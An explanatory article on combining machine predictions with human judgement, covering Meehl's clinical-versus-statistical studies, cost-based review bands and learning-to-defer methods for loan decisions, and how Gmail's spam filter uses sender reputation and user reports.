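# Combining machine prediction with human judgement in spam filtering, credit scoring and forecasting

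## What the machine predicts and what the person decides

Email providers must repeatedly predict whether a message is spam, lenders whether an applicant will repay a loan, retailers how many jars of sauce a shop will sell next week, and forecasting teams whether a government will fall by December. A statistical model trained on past cases can make these predictions quickly and cheaply. People still overrule some of the results, change others, average their own estimates with the model's, or set the rules under which it runs. Researchers have compared human with mechanical prediction since the 1920s, but whether combining the two works better than either alone is a newer and harder question.

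### Prediction and judgement

Suppose a woman asks a bank for 10,000 dollars to buy a van for her delivery business. The bank doesn't know whether she will repay, but a model it built from earlier borrowers' records puts the probability of default at 10%. That number is a prediction, an estimate of something unknown. To decide whether to lend, the bank also needs to know how much it would gain if she repays and lose if she defaults.

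In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017) call the work of determining those payoffs "judgement". In their model, a decision-maker chooses between a risky action, whose payoff depends on how things turn out, and a safe action, which always pays the same. Here lending is the risky action and declining is the safe one.

Suppose the bank earns 1,000 dollars in interest if she repays and loses 6,000 if she defaults. With a predicted 10% chance of default, the expected gain from lending is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 6,000 = 300 dollars, so the bank should lend. Then a loan officer points out that used vans of this kind fetch almost nothing at auction, so the loss would be nearer the full 10,000. With the same 10% prediction, the expected gain becomes 900 − 1,000 = −100 dollars, and the bank should decline.

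Judgement takes effort, because someone has to work out what each possible outcome would be worth. That's easy with two outcomes, but a real borrower may also pay late, repay early or ask for new terms, and each possibility needs its own payoff. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, concluded that prediction and judgement are complements so long as judgement isn't too difficult, which means that better predictions make it more worthwhile to work out the payoffs. They also found that when there are very many possible outcomes, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether the improvement allows the decision to be automated.

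Loan officers also bring facts that this economic model leaves out. An applicant may explain, for example, that the lawsuit on her record was a dispute with a landlord that has since been settled. Such knowledge is hard to record as data and is called soft information. Strictly speaking, it improves the prediction and doesn't change the payoffs, but it reaches the decision through a person, and people usually use the word judgement for both soft information and the valuing of payoffs. The two need different tests, because a bank can check an officer's hunches about borrowers against what they later repaid, but repayment records can't show how much the bank should mind turning away a good customer.

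### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A model gives each case a number, called its score. A bank can use scores just to rank applicants from safest to riskiest, or it can read them as probabilities, as in the van example. The second use requires calibrated scores, which match actual frequencies. For example, about 20% of applicants with a score of 20% default.

Good ranking and good calibration don't imply each other. A model that gives every applicant the bank's overall default rate is calibrated but useless for choosing between them. If a model's scores are all half the true probability, it still ranks applicants perfectly, but the bank will overestimate its expected profit. With the first set of payoffs, the bank would expect to earn 300 dollars on the van loan at a score of 10%, while the true risk of 20% implies an expected loss of 400.

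To turn scores into actions, the bank picks a threshold, the score at which it switches from approving to declining. A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, such as a good borrower refused or a wanted message blocked. A false negative is a case wrongly let through, such as a borrower who defaults or spam that reaches the inbox. For example, if 60 of 1,000 applicants would default and the bank declines the 150 with the highest scores, including 35 of those 60, it makes 115 false positives and 25 false negatives. A stricter threshold would catch more defaulters but turn away more good borrowers, and a looser one would do the reverse. The right setting depends on how bad each error is relative to the other.

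The bank can also see one error more easily than the other. The 25 bad loans show up in its accounts, but the 115 good borrowers it refused never got a loan to repay, so the bank can't tell them from the 35 applicants it was right to refuse. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, and it makes a lender's own records a poor guide to whether it is too cautious.

Demand forecasts fit this scheme less neatly because each forecast is a quantity, which can be too high or too low. Changing that number is called an adjustment, while reversing a yes-or-no recommendation is called an override.

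### Where people come in

In some organisations a person decides every case. A loan officer, for example, reads the model's score as advice, along with the rest of the file, and then makes the decision. Staff time then limits how many cases the organisation can handle, and the quality of the decisions depends on whether officers can tell good advice from bad.

In other systems, people handle only selected cases. A bank might automatically approve applications that score below 5%, decline those above 20%, and send the rest to an officer. The middle range is called the review band, and handing a case to the officer is called deferral. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, point out that under deferral only one party makes the final judgement, whereas a person who receives advice has to combine two assessments. So deferral can fail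 because the wrong cases reach the officer, even if the officer handles each of them well.

A person can also supervise the whole system without normally reviewing individual applications. Supervisors choose the model and the threshold, check samples of past decisions, and watch for drift. Drift is a change in the cases, or in how they relate to outcomes, that makes a trained model less accurate. A supervisor's mistake can affect thousands of applicants at once. Many lenders could combine all of these arrangements, with a risk committee supervising the model and officers reviewing applications in the review band.

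How much human attention is possible at all varies enormously with the task. The entries below are typical orders of magnitude.

| Task | Volume | Time per case | Cost of each error | When the truth becomes known | What a person may know that is missing from the model's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Up to billions of messages a day at a large provider | A fraction of a second to a few seconds | False positive: a wanted message goes unread. False negative: a nuisance, or a successful fraud | Minutes to days, if the recipient reports or rescues the message; often never | Whether the recipient knows the sender or asked for the mail |
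| Loans | Thousands to millions of applications a year per lender | Seconds by machine; minutes to days for an officer | False positive: lost interest, and a good borrower without credit. False negative: lost principal | Months to years, and only for approved loans | Soft information, such as the story behind a lawsuit or a gap in income |
| Product demand | Thousands of products or more, with new forecasts each week or month | Seconds to minutes for the items a planner looks at | Too high: unsold stock. Too low: empty shelves and lost sales | Days to months, though sales understate demand when stock runs out | A coming promotion, or a large customer about to leave |
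| World events | Dozens to hundreds of questions at a time | Minutes to days | Too high: needless precautions. Too low: no preparation | On the date the question closes, weeks to years later | Fresh news, or a close reading of the question's wording |

No provider can employ people to read each message before delivery, so recipients make most of the human decisions in spam filtering. Event forecasters, by contrast, have few enough questions to think about each one. Feedback also comes at different speeds. A planner sees the result of last month's adjustments and could learn from it, while a loan officer may have changed jobs before the loan goes bad.

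### Meehl and the broken leg

The question of whether a person or a formula predicts better is older than machine learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared a clinician and a formula given the same facts about a person, where the clinician combines the facts in his head and the formula combines them mechanically. Both are making predictions in the economists' sense, so the comparison doesn't bear on who should weigh the outcomes.

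Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, traced the earliest such comparison to 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many were favourable. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, against 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. When prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would violate parole, one was right 30% of the time and another 51%; Burgess's count was right 51% of the time. On the men they expected to succeed, the psychiatrists did about as well as the count. They were undecided about a sizeable share of the men, while the count produced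 a forecast for everyone.

Experts can have more information than an equation and still predict no better. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only two numbers, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both numbers, plus personality inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. According to Grove and Meehl, the counsellors were as accurate as the equation for women and less accurate for men.

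Meehl had about 20 studies to draw on in 1954. The later review that Grove and Meehl describe covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, and counted a difference as decisive if it was roughly as large as the gap between hit rates of 60% and 50%. Formulas were decisively better in 64 studies, the two methods were about equal in another 64, and clinicians were better in 8. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. Their experience made little or no difference.

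Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature in the 8 exceptions and found none. They attributed the exceptions to chance and to the clinicians' additional information, but conceded that a reader with more faith in clinicians could see a small set of settings where informal judgement does better. Recht reports similar results from a separate 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which 52% of 48 predictions favoured statistical methods, 10% favoured clinicians, and the rest were comparable.

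Recht thinks the result is close to inevitable given how Meehl set up the contest. The outcomes are few, the data are machine-readable, and the judges score each method by its average over many cases. Consider all the applicants whose records are identical, and let *q* be the share of them who default. If the penalty for a prediction *p* is the squared distance from the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), then giving the whole group the same *p* costs, on average,

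(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

and this is smallest when *p* = *q*. With *q* at 10%, the best attainable penalty is 0.09. An officer who has only those same records, and who says 5% for half of the group and 15% for the other half on a feeling that has nothing to do with who defaults, pays 0.0925. The officer's sense that each applicant is different may be quite true, but it costs accuracy unless it separates the defaulters from the rest.

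This argument assumes that the future will resemble the past, and in practice it also needs enough past cases to estimate *q*. It doesn't count against a person who knows a fact that is missing from the records. Meehl recognised this, and his example has become the standard one. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, because he nearly always does. This Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that would be right to lower the probability to almost zero. A broken-leg case is one in which a person knows a rare and decisive fact that is missing from the model's data. For the woman with the delivery business, it might be yesterday's news that her only large client has gone bankrupt.

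Meehl accepted that clinicians might spot such cases, but insisted on counting how often they were right. People can also imagine such cases, and an officer who finds a special circumstance in every third file will mostly be overruling a formula that was correct.

### Augmentation and synergy

Professionals often answered Meehl that they used both methods. Grove and Meehl called this a plausible-sounding compromise that avoids the issue, since someone with one applicant and one file still has to combine the facts somehow. Their point doesn't show how well people decide when they already have the formula's answer, as most loan officers and demand planners do today.

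*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of success when a person works with a machine. Augmentation means that the two together do better than the person alone, and synergy means that they do better than either alone. In one experiment described in the paper, people trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time unaided and 69% with the machine's help, which is augmentation. The machine alone was right 73% of the time, so there was no synergy. When the same experimenters had people classify pictures of birds, accuracy was 81% for people alone, 73% for the machine alone and 90% for the two together, which is synergy.

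Across many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with a machine did better on average than people alone (augmentation), but not better than whichever of the two did better alone (synergy). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern for generative AI. Augmentation can be the right goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A company that is free to automate and cares only about accuracy needs synergy, so a study that reports only how much the machine helped people doesn't show whether that company should keep them.

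Campagner and colleagues worked out what synergy requires. Suppose that whenever person and machine agree, their shared answer stands. The pair can then differ from the machine only where the person overrides it, so

accuracy of the pair − accuracy of the machine = share of cases with a correct override − share with a mistaken one.

If the machine is more accurate than the person, synergy depends on whether people find real exceptions to its predictions more often than imaginary ones. In one of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, radiologists classified knee scans, first unaided and then with advice from a simulated AI system. They kept their own reading against the advice correctly 202 times and mistakenly 238 times. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, while the system alone would have reached 80%. In another study, endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal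 lesions with a real tool. They kept their own judgement against its advice correctly 954 times and mistakenly 251 times. Their accuracy was 77% alone and 80% with the tool, which scored 73% by itself. Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies.

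## Deciding which cases go to a person

A bank that lets officers overrule its model on any application will gain from some overrides and lose from others. It can instead let the model decide most applications and refer to officers only those where a review is likely to be worth the time. To choose them well, the bank needs to know the cost of approving a loan that defaults, the cost of rejecting one that would have been repaid, and the cost of a review. It also needs an estimate of how often the officer will be right.

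### The cost rule and the review band

Suppose a bad loan costs the bank 10 and refusing a good borrower costs it 1. Let *p* be the applicant's calibrated probability of default. Approving costs 10*p* on average, because the bank loses 10 only if the borrower defaults. Declining costs 1 − *p*, because the bank loses 1 only if the applicant would have repaid. So the bank should approve when

10*p* < 1 − *p*,

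which means when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. If a bad loan cost 20, the cutoff would be 1/21, or just under 5%. A cutoff of 50% is right only when the two errors cost the same.

Suppose the bank can send the application to an officer for 0.5, which covers her time and the delay to the applicant, and that she always decides correctly. Approving without review is cheaper than 0.5 when *p* is below 0.05, and declining without review is cheaper when *p* is above 0.5. Review is cheapest for applications in between, which form the review band. It saves the most, 0.41, when *p* is 1/11, because either automatic action would then cost 0.91. It saves nothing when *p* is 0.5, even though that is where the borrower's behaviour is most uncertain.

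Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the option of not deciding back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, in which a classifier could reject a case instead of guessing. If every wrong reading carries a penalty of 1 and every rejection a fixed penalty *c*, the classifier should reject a character when its most probable reading has a probability below 1 − *c*. With a rejection penalty of 0.1, it should reject any character it can't identify with at least 90% probability. A fixed penalty doesn't account for how well a person handles the rejected case.

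Loan officers do make mistakes. Suppose the officer errs on 5% of applications, equally often with good and bad borrowers. A review then costs

0.5 + 0.05 × (10*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.55 + 0.45*p*,

and the review band shrinks to between about 0.058 and 0.31. Most of the loss is at the top. The cost of declining changes slowly with *p*, so a small rise in the cost of review makes declining the cheaper choice for a wide range of applicants. The table repeats the calculation for officers of different quality, and for a review price of 0.7.

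| Officer's error rate | Review band at a price of 0.5 | Review band at a price of 0.7 | Highest price worth paying for any review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 to 0.50 | 0.070 to 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 0.058 to 0.31 | 0.079 to 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.066 to 0.21 | 0.088 to 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.085 to 0.11 | none | 0.55 |

At a price of 0.5, an officer who errs on more than 22.5% of applications isn't worth asking about anyone.

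These numbers depend on calibrated scores. If the scores were half the true risk, the bank would approve an applicant with an 8% risk without asking the officer. A review band may also miss unfamiliar cases when the model assigns them high-confidence scores, since those scores can fall outside the band.

### Limited staff time

Setting the price at 0.5 assumes that an officer is available. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications a day with the scores below, and its officers make no mistakes.

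| Score | Applicants | Cheaper automatic action, and its cost | Saving from a review at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | Approve, 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 6% | 150 | Approve, 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 100 | Decline, 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 80 | Decline, 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 40% | 50 | Decline, 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 20 | Decline, 0.3 | −0.2 |

The bank would like to review 380 of these applicants, everyone scored from 6% to 40%. If its officers have time for only 180, it should skip the applicants scored at 6% and 40%, whose reviews save least. The other 180 reviews save 100 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.3 = 64.

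The bank would make the same choice if it had unlimited staff and each review cost 0.7, because the band would then run from 0.07 to 0.30. Economists call the extra 0.2 a shadow price. It is what the officer's time would have been worth on another file, and no one receives it. In this example, any total price between 0.6 and 0.8 leads to the same selection, since one more review would save 0.1 and one fewer would lose 0.3.

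Filling the 180 places with the applicants whose scores are nearest 50% would be a mistake, because the bank would review everyone at 40%, 70% and 20%, plus 30 of the applicants at 10%, and save only 37.

### Learning to defer

So far we have assumed that the officer has the same error rate on every file. In reality, she may be much better than the model on some applications and worse on others, which is another reason not to refer the model's least certain cases.

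Suppose the officer can read 100 of 200 files, and both kinds of error count equally. Half the files come from freelancers with short credit histories. The model is right about 60% of these and the officer about 55%, because her questions turn up little that helps. The other half come from applicants with a lawsuit on record. The model is right about 80% of these and the officer about 95%, because she can ask what the lawsuit was about. With full automation, the bank gets 140 files right. If it refers the freelancers to the officer because the model is less certain about them, it gets 55 + 80 = 135 right, fewer than with full automation. If it refers the lawsuit files instead, it gets 60 + 95 = 155 right.

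Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a system to make this comparison, and named the approach learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed it further in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. As Mou and colleagues set out the problem, the system has a classifier, which predicts the outcome, and a referral rule *r*, which is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it doesn't. Training aims to minimise the average of

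(1 − *r*) × machine's error + *r* × person's error,

where an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The ideal classifier picks the most probable outcome. The ideal rule refers a case whenever the person's probability of being right is at least as high as the probability of that outcome. Both probabilities depend on the data that the model has about the case, though the person may also draw on soft information.

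A computer can't easily minimise this average directly, because training makes small changes to the model, while each error jumps between 0 and 1. One remedy is to replace the yes-or-no referral with a probability of referring. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) do this in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, where each case's loss is a weighted mix of the machine's error and the person's. If the person was right and the machine wrong, the loss falls as the probability of referring similar cases rises. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2018 method as having two stages, with separate models for the prediction and the referral, but Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, describe both the 2018 and the 2020 methods as learning the two together.

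Mozannar and Sontag treated "refer" as one more possible answer. For a loan, the system divides a total of 1 between "repay", "default" and "refer", and picks the answer with the largest share. The loss on a training case is

−ln(share of the true outcome) − ln(share of "refer"),

where the second term counts only if the officer was right about that case. Suppose the shares are 0.5 for "repay", 0.2 for "default" and 0.3 for "refer", and the borrower repaid. If the officer had also predicted repayment, the loss is 0.69 + 1.20 = 1.89, and training can reduce it by raising the share of "refer". If she had predicted default, the loss is just 0.69, and training takes share away from "refer".

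Suppose 70% of a large group of applicants with identical data repay, and the officer is right about 80% of the group. The average loss is lowest when the shares of "repay", "default" and "refer" are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, or 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Refer" has the largest share, so the system refers these applicants. In general, the system refers a case when the officer's probability of being right is higher than the probability of the most likely outcome, exactly as in the ideal rule. "Consistent" in the paper's title means that the system will match the ideal rule in this way, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

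This objective treats all errors alike and assigns no cost to a review, so a lender can't use it unchanged. For example, an applicant might have a default probability of 1/11, and the officer might err 20% of the time. Predicting repayment would be right 91% of the time, so a system trained for accuracy would never refer the case. But every wrong prediction would be an expensive default, and the officer would catch most of these. With the costs used earlier, the expected cost is 0.86 for a review and 0.91 for the cheapest automatic action, so the bank should refer the case.

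The bank should add the price of a review to the expected cost of the officer's errors on files of that kind. It may then treat two applicants with the same 20% score differently. If the officer errs on 5% of files like the first applicant's, the total is 0.64, which is less than the 0.80 cost of declining, so the bank should send her the file. If she errs on 15% of files like the second applicant's, the total is 0.92, and the bank should decline without a review.

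### Capacity and queues

Wu, Kher and Smyth proved in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) that shadow prices still work when the people and models sharing the work have different strengths. Each party handles a fixed share of the cases, for example 10% for a person and 90% for a model. The best rule subtracts a constant for each party, its shadow price, from that party's probability of being right on a case, then gives the case to the party with the highest result. With one person and one model, the person gets the cases where her advantage over the model is greatest, up to her share. In the earlier example, those are the lawsuit files.

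Nobody knows these probabilities at the start, so Wu and colleagues' system estimates them from results as the work goes on. It also applies a penalty that grows whenever a party has received more than its share of cases. Because every party keeps getting some cases, the system keeps updating its estimates for all of them.

Wu and colleagues compared this learned assignment with random assignment in the same proportions. In one test, two simple classifiers, each trained on medical images from a different hospital, divided 2,000 images from a third. When each handled half, learned assignment had an error rate of about 23%. A benchmark based on all the test results, with no capacity limits, had an error rate of 16%. In another test, two language models answered multiple-choice questions. One was right 47% of the time and the other 32%, but the weaker model did better on college chemistry. In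 a further test, two models trained on different columns of a bank's data predicted which customers would take out a term deposit, using 12,357 cases. Only the fourth main test used a real person's answers, from one annotator who classified noisy photographs alongside an image-recognition model.

Learned assignment beat random assignment in all four. It didn't always beat giving every case to whichever was better, the person or the model, because each had to handle a fixed share and some cases therefore went to the weaker one. A bank that must keep its loan officers busy could choose their cases well and still do worse than with full automation. The experiments also assumed that the right answer is known immediately after each decision, but a lender finds out much later whether a loan will be repaid.

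A fixed share takes no account of how many files are waiting. Saketos and colleagues added a queue to the cost rule. For a language model whose answers an expert can check, they showed that the system should refer an answer when

cost of a wrong answer × probability that it is wrong > price of a review + cost of the extra waiting it causes.

A longer queue means a longer wait, so an answer that would go to the expert in a quiet hour may go straight to the user in a busy one. In the loan example, if the full cost of a review rises from 0.5 to 0.7 as the queue grows, the review band for a perfect officer narrows from 0.05–0.50 to 0.07–0.30.

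The experiments set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert could finish one review in about 35% of rounds. If reviews never had to queue, the system should refer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With queueing, the formula lowers that cutoff to about 69% when no questions are waiting, and lowers it further as they accumulate.

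The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. The model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. This measure worked reasonably well for mathematics but was almost useless for medicine. Even when all 20 medical answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. When fewer agreed, accuracy hardly varied with the level of agreement. On the medical questions, a rule that treated this share as the true probability that the answer was right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best rule that learned from reviews. Referring the least confident medical answers first would also have made little sense, since they were hardly more likely to be wrong than many of the others.

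The system received feedback on an answer only if it referred the question to a person. If a type of answer was right the first few times, the system could wrongly classify it as safe and stop referring it, so no later reviews would correct the error. This is the selective labels problem again. Saketos and colleagues dealt with it by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews had come back, which means that some early reviews are unnecessary.

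These experiments used real model answers, but they simulated the queue and assumed that the experts were always right. That assumption may be reasonable for experts answering mathematics problems. It isn't reasonable for loan officers, and a bank has to wait until the borrower repays or defaults to learn whether the decision was right.

### Tired reviewers and changing skill

An officer's error rate may depend on the time of day or on how many files she has already read. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

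Suppose the loan officer errs on 5% of files in the morning and 10% in the afternoon. At a price of 0.5, her review band shrinks from 0.058–0.31 to 0.066–0.21. An applicant scored 0.25 should go to her in the morning but receive an automatic refusal in the afternoon. This lowers the bank's average costs, but two identical applicants can get different treatment because of the time of day. None of the objectives described here includes a penalty for that difference.

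If fatigue depends on workload, each referral also makes the officer slightly worse at judging the next case, so the system should save her for the cases where she'll be most useful. Zhang and colleagues trained a system to do this by trial and error over many simulated sessions, keeping count of the cases it had already referred. The simulated reviewers improved briefly as they warmed up and then declined. In the sessions with everyday photographs, their accuracy began at 70–90%, peaked at 80–100% and could fall as low as 40–50%.

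Zhang and colleagues summarised each method's accuracy across every possible division of work between reviewer and machine, as a score out of 100. Their method beat four earlier ones on all four image collections:

| Images | Fatigue-aware method | Best of the four earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (100 categories) | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photographs sorted by emotion | 64.4 | 63.3 |
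| Mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |

On the everyday photographs, with all methods trained for the given fatigue pattern, the advantage was 0.8 points when the reviewers hardly tired and 5.0 points when they tired fast. Dividing the work was more accurate than either party alone when the reviewers tired at a normal or fast rate, but no more accurate than giving all of it to one party when they hardly tired.

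Simulated reviewers, not real people, made all of these decisions. For what they call a real-world study, Zhang and colleagues simulated reviewers of colon tissue using a published curve of radiologists' performance on mammograms, which fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The simulated reviewers' chance of error depended only on how many cases they had seen, not on the image, so the study leaves out the situation in the lawsuit example, where the officer is better on particular files.

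Reviewers can also improve with practice or recover after lunch. Mou and colleagues call changes in either direction expert drift, and they built a system that allows for it. One version learns a separate referral rule for each position in a work session. Another also accounts for whether the reviewer was right on the most recent referred case with a known result.

Mou and colleagues tested both versions on small photographs, with simulated reviewers based on the accuracy patterns of three real annotators. An ordinary system that ignored time was right 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% of the time with the three simulated reviewers. The version with feedback was right 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% of the time. They then replayed the annotators' actual answers, 200 from each, and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With so few answers, the smallest gain could be chance. This replay is the best evidence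 from real people in the work on fatigue and drift described here, but it covers only three annotators on an easy task.

Their other tests all used simulated reviewers. For chest X-rays, they took a published pattern of radiologists' fatigue over a working week and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart. The system's average score rose from 0.79 to 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For hate speech on Twitter, they invented three accuracy curves, and the version with feedback improved accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

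Most of the improvement on the photographs came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer reduced the improvement by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern, such as during a temporary drop in accuracy. But a system that stops referring cases to a tired reviewer gets no new evidence about her, so it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally referring a case to check. They also warn that employers could use records of reviewers' performance to monitor individual workers.

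### Records of how reviewers perform

All of these methods need data on people as well as on cases, and the requirements grow as the rule becomes more refined.

| Rule | Records of reviewers that it needs | Difficulty for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review band | The price of a review and the officers' average error rate | Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Learning to defer | The officer's own decision on many past files, with the outcomes | Officers have seen only some kinds of file |
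| Assignment with fixed shares (Wu and colleagues) | Each party's results by type of case, updated continually | Results take months or years |
| Referral to a queue (Saketos and colleagues) | Arrival rates, review times and the expert's answers | The officer's decision isn't the true outcome |
| Allowing for fatigue (Zhang and colleagues) | The number of cases already reviewed, and a plausible range of fatigue curves | Files differ in how tiring they are |
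| Allowing for drift (Mou and colleagues) | Decisions in the order they were made, with later checks | An officer's skill may change before her loans mature |

Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary learning to defer uses the person's prediction on every training case. A bank that already has a review band won't have these predictions, because its officers have only decided the files inside the band. It could fill the gap by sending officers a small random sample of all applications. To learn whether refusals were right, it would also have to approve some applicants it would normally decline. With the costs used here, approving an applicant with a 30% risk of default costs 3 on average, against 0.7 for declining, so a hundred such loans would cost the bank an extra 230.

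Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) estimate a single curve, which gives the probability that a person classifies a case correctly when shown a calibrated machine probability of, say, 10% or 40%. A designer can use this curve to compare ways of automating some cases and passing others to people, provided that people's accuracy at a given machine probability doesn't change with the arrangement. They report that the curve accurately predicted people's performance under arrangements not used to estimate it. But because it averages over everything else about a case, it can't show which cases with the same machine probability would benefit most from a person's judgement.

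Reviewers also differ, so each officer may need her own thresholds. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) studied this with 150 loan specialists in *Calibrated Coarsening*. The thresholds in their study control what the officer sees of the machine's prediction, such as whether an applicant's score is above 50%, but not which files she receives. Using a statistical model and the specialists' past decisions, they predicted that about 45% of the specialists would get a personal threshold different from the common one, and that personal thresholds would raise accuracy by an average of 2.5 percentage points.

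Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a randomised trial to test personal thresholds directly. They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan officers, underwriters and processors, work out each one's best threshold from a first round of decisions, and measure accuracy in a second round. In May 2025 they added a comparison with whichever common policy did best in the first round, according to the change log at the American Economic Association's trial registry (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). This makes the test harder to pass, because personal thresholds now have to beat that policy as well as the common one recommended by theory. The trial was due to end in June 2025, but in March 2026 its registry entry still listed it as ongoing, with no results.

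## Spam filtering: correcting the filter through its users

A bank can send a few hundred loan applications a day to its officers for review. Google (2022) told the US Federal Election Commission in a legal filing that Gmail's filters block nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. At five seconds per message, checking the blocked messages alone would occupy more than 800,000 people around the clock. Senders and recipients would also have to accept strangers reading their mail.

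People mostly correct the filter after it has acted. Recipients use the "Report spam" and "Not spam" buttons, company administrators review quarantined messages, and security analysts read suspicious messages that employees report. Engineers also set the filter's rules. Bursztein (2016), in *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users*, recalls that Gmail accepted .lnk files (Windows shortcuts) until attackers found a way to spread malware with them. An emergency system let Gmail's staff quickly block all such files.

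### From sender to folder

Suppose a theatre emails its monthly programme to 10,000 Gmail users. Gmail first checks whether the message comes from the theatre's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. SPF checks the sending server against a list that the domain's owner publishes, and DKIM verifies a digital signature on the message. Both checks concern the sender's identity, and a spammer can pass them. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007), Google's account of its filter, describes spammers opening thousands of accounts at reputable free email services, whose outgoing mail passes these checks.

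Once Gmail has identified a message's sender, it can look up the sender's record. Taylor and colleagues described a reputation score based on the amounts of spam and wanted mail from each source, such as a domain or a server's IP address. The counts came from both users' clicks and the filter's own classifications. Messages from sources with a very low reputation went straight to spam. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, a help page for bulk senders, lists four reputation ratings: bad, low, medium and high.

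If the theatre has a medium rating, its reputation doesn't determine whether its message is spam. A trained model then combines many features of the message and its sender into a probability that the message is spam. Google's model used decision trees and logistic regression in 2007, and neural networks had been added by 2015, according to eWeek's *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts* (2015).

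Bursztein explains that Gmail treats a wanted message in the spam folder as worse than spam in the inbox, because the recipient may never see the wanted message but can remove the spam with a swipe. If the first error were 20 times as bad, Gmail would, under the cost rule for loans, put a message in the spam folder only when its spam probability was above 20/21, or about 95%. Phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, can do far more harm than advertisements, so they justify a lower threshold. If Gmail discovers after delivery that a link leads to a phishing page, it can show a red warning banner above the message.

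A recipient can change where Gmail puts the theatre's messages. According to Google's 2022 filing, later messages will generally go to spam if she has moved an earlier one there. Adding the theatre to her contacts will generally bring its messages to her inbox, unless Gmail detects something like malware.

### From a report back to the filter

When a subscriber clicks "Report spam", she affects other people's mail as well as her own. Her report counts against the sender's reputation and can become an example for training the model. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that if recipients often report a domain's messages, its future messages are more likely to go to spam.

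Google tells senders to keep their spam rate, the share of messages that recipients report, below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. For the theatre's 10,000 messages, those limits are 10 and 30 reports. According to the trade site emailexpert's *Gmail's 0.1% spam threshold just became a warning, not a target*, many senders treated rates between the two as safe, but Postmaster Tools now warns anyone above 0.1%. At 0.3%, Gmail can start to reject the mail or send it to spam.

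A sender can have a low spam rate even when many recipients don't want its mail, because Google counts only reports on messages that reached the inbox. Suppose 40 of the theatre's 10,000 subscribers report its programme, a rate of 0.4%. Gmail then sends 9,000 copies of the next programme to spam folders and 1,000 to the inboxes of subscribers who usually open the theatre's mail. If one of those 1,000 reports it, the rate falls to 0.1%, although nine in ten subscribers didn't get the programme in their inboxes. Google's help page gives this explanation for suspiciously low rates, and for high rates that suddenly drop to zero.

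The filter's mistakes can also reinforce themselves. According to the help page, messages that Gmail automatically flags as spam damage the sender's reputation. If Gmail wrongly sends the theatre's programme to spam, that can lower its reputation and make the same mistake more likely next month, unless enough subscribers look in the spam folder and click "Not spam".

### Labels that users don't provide

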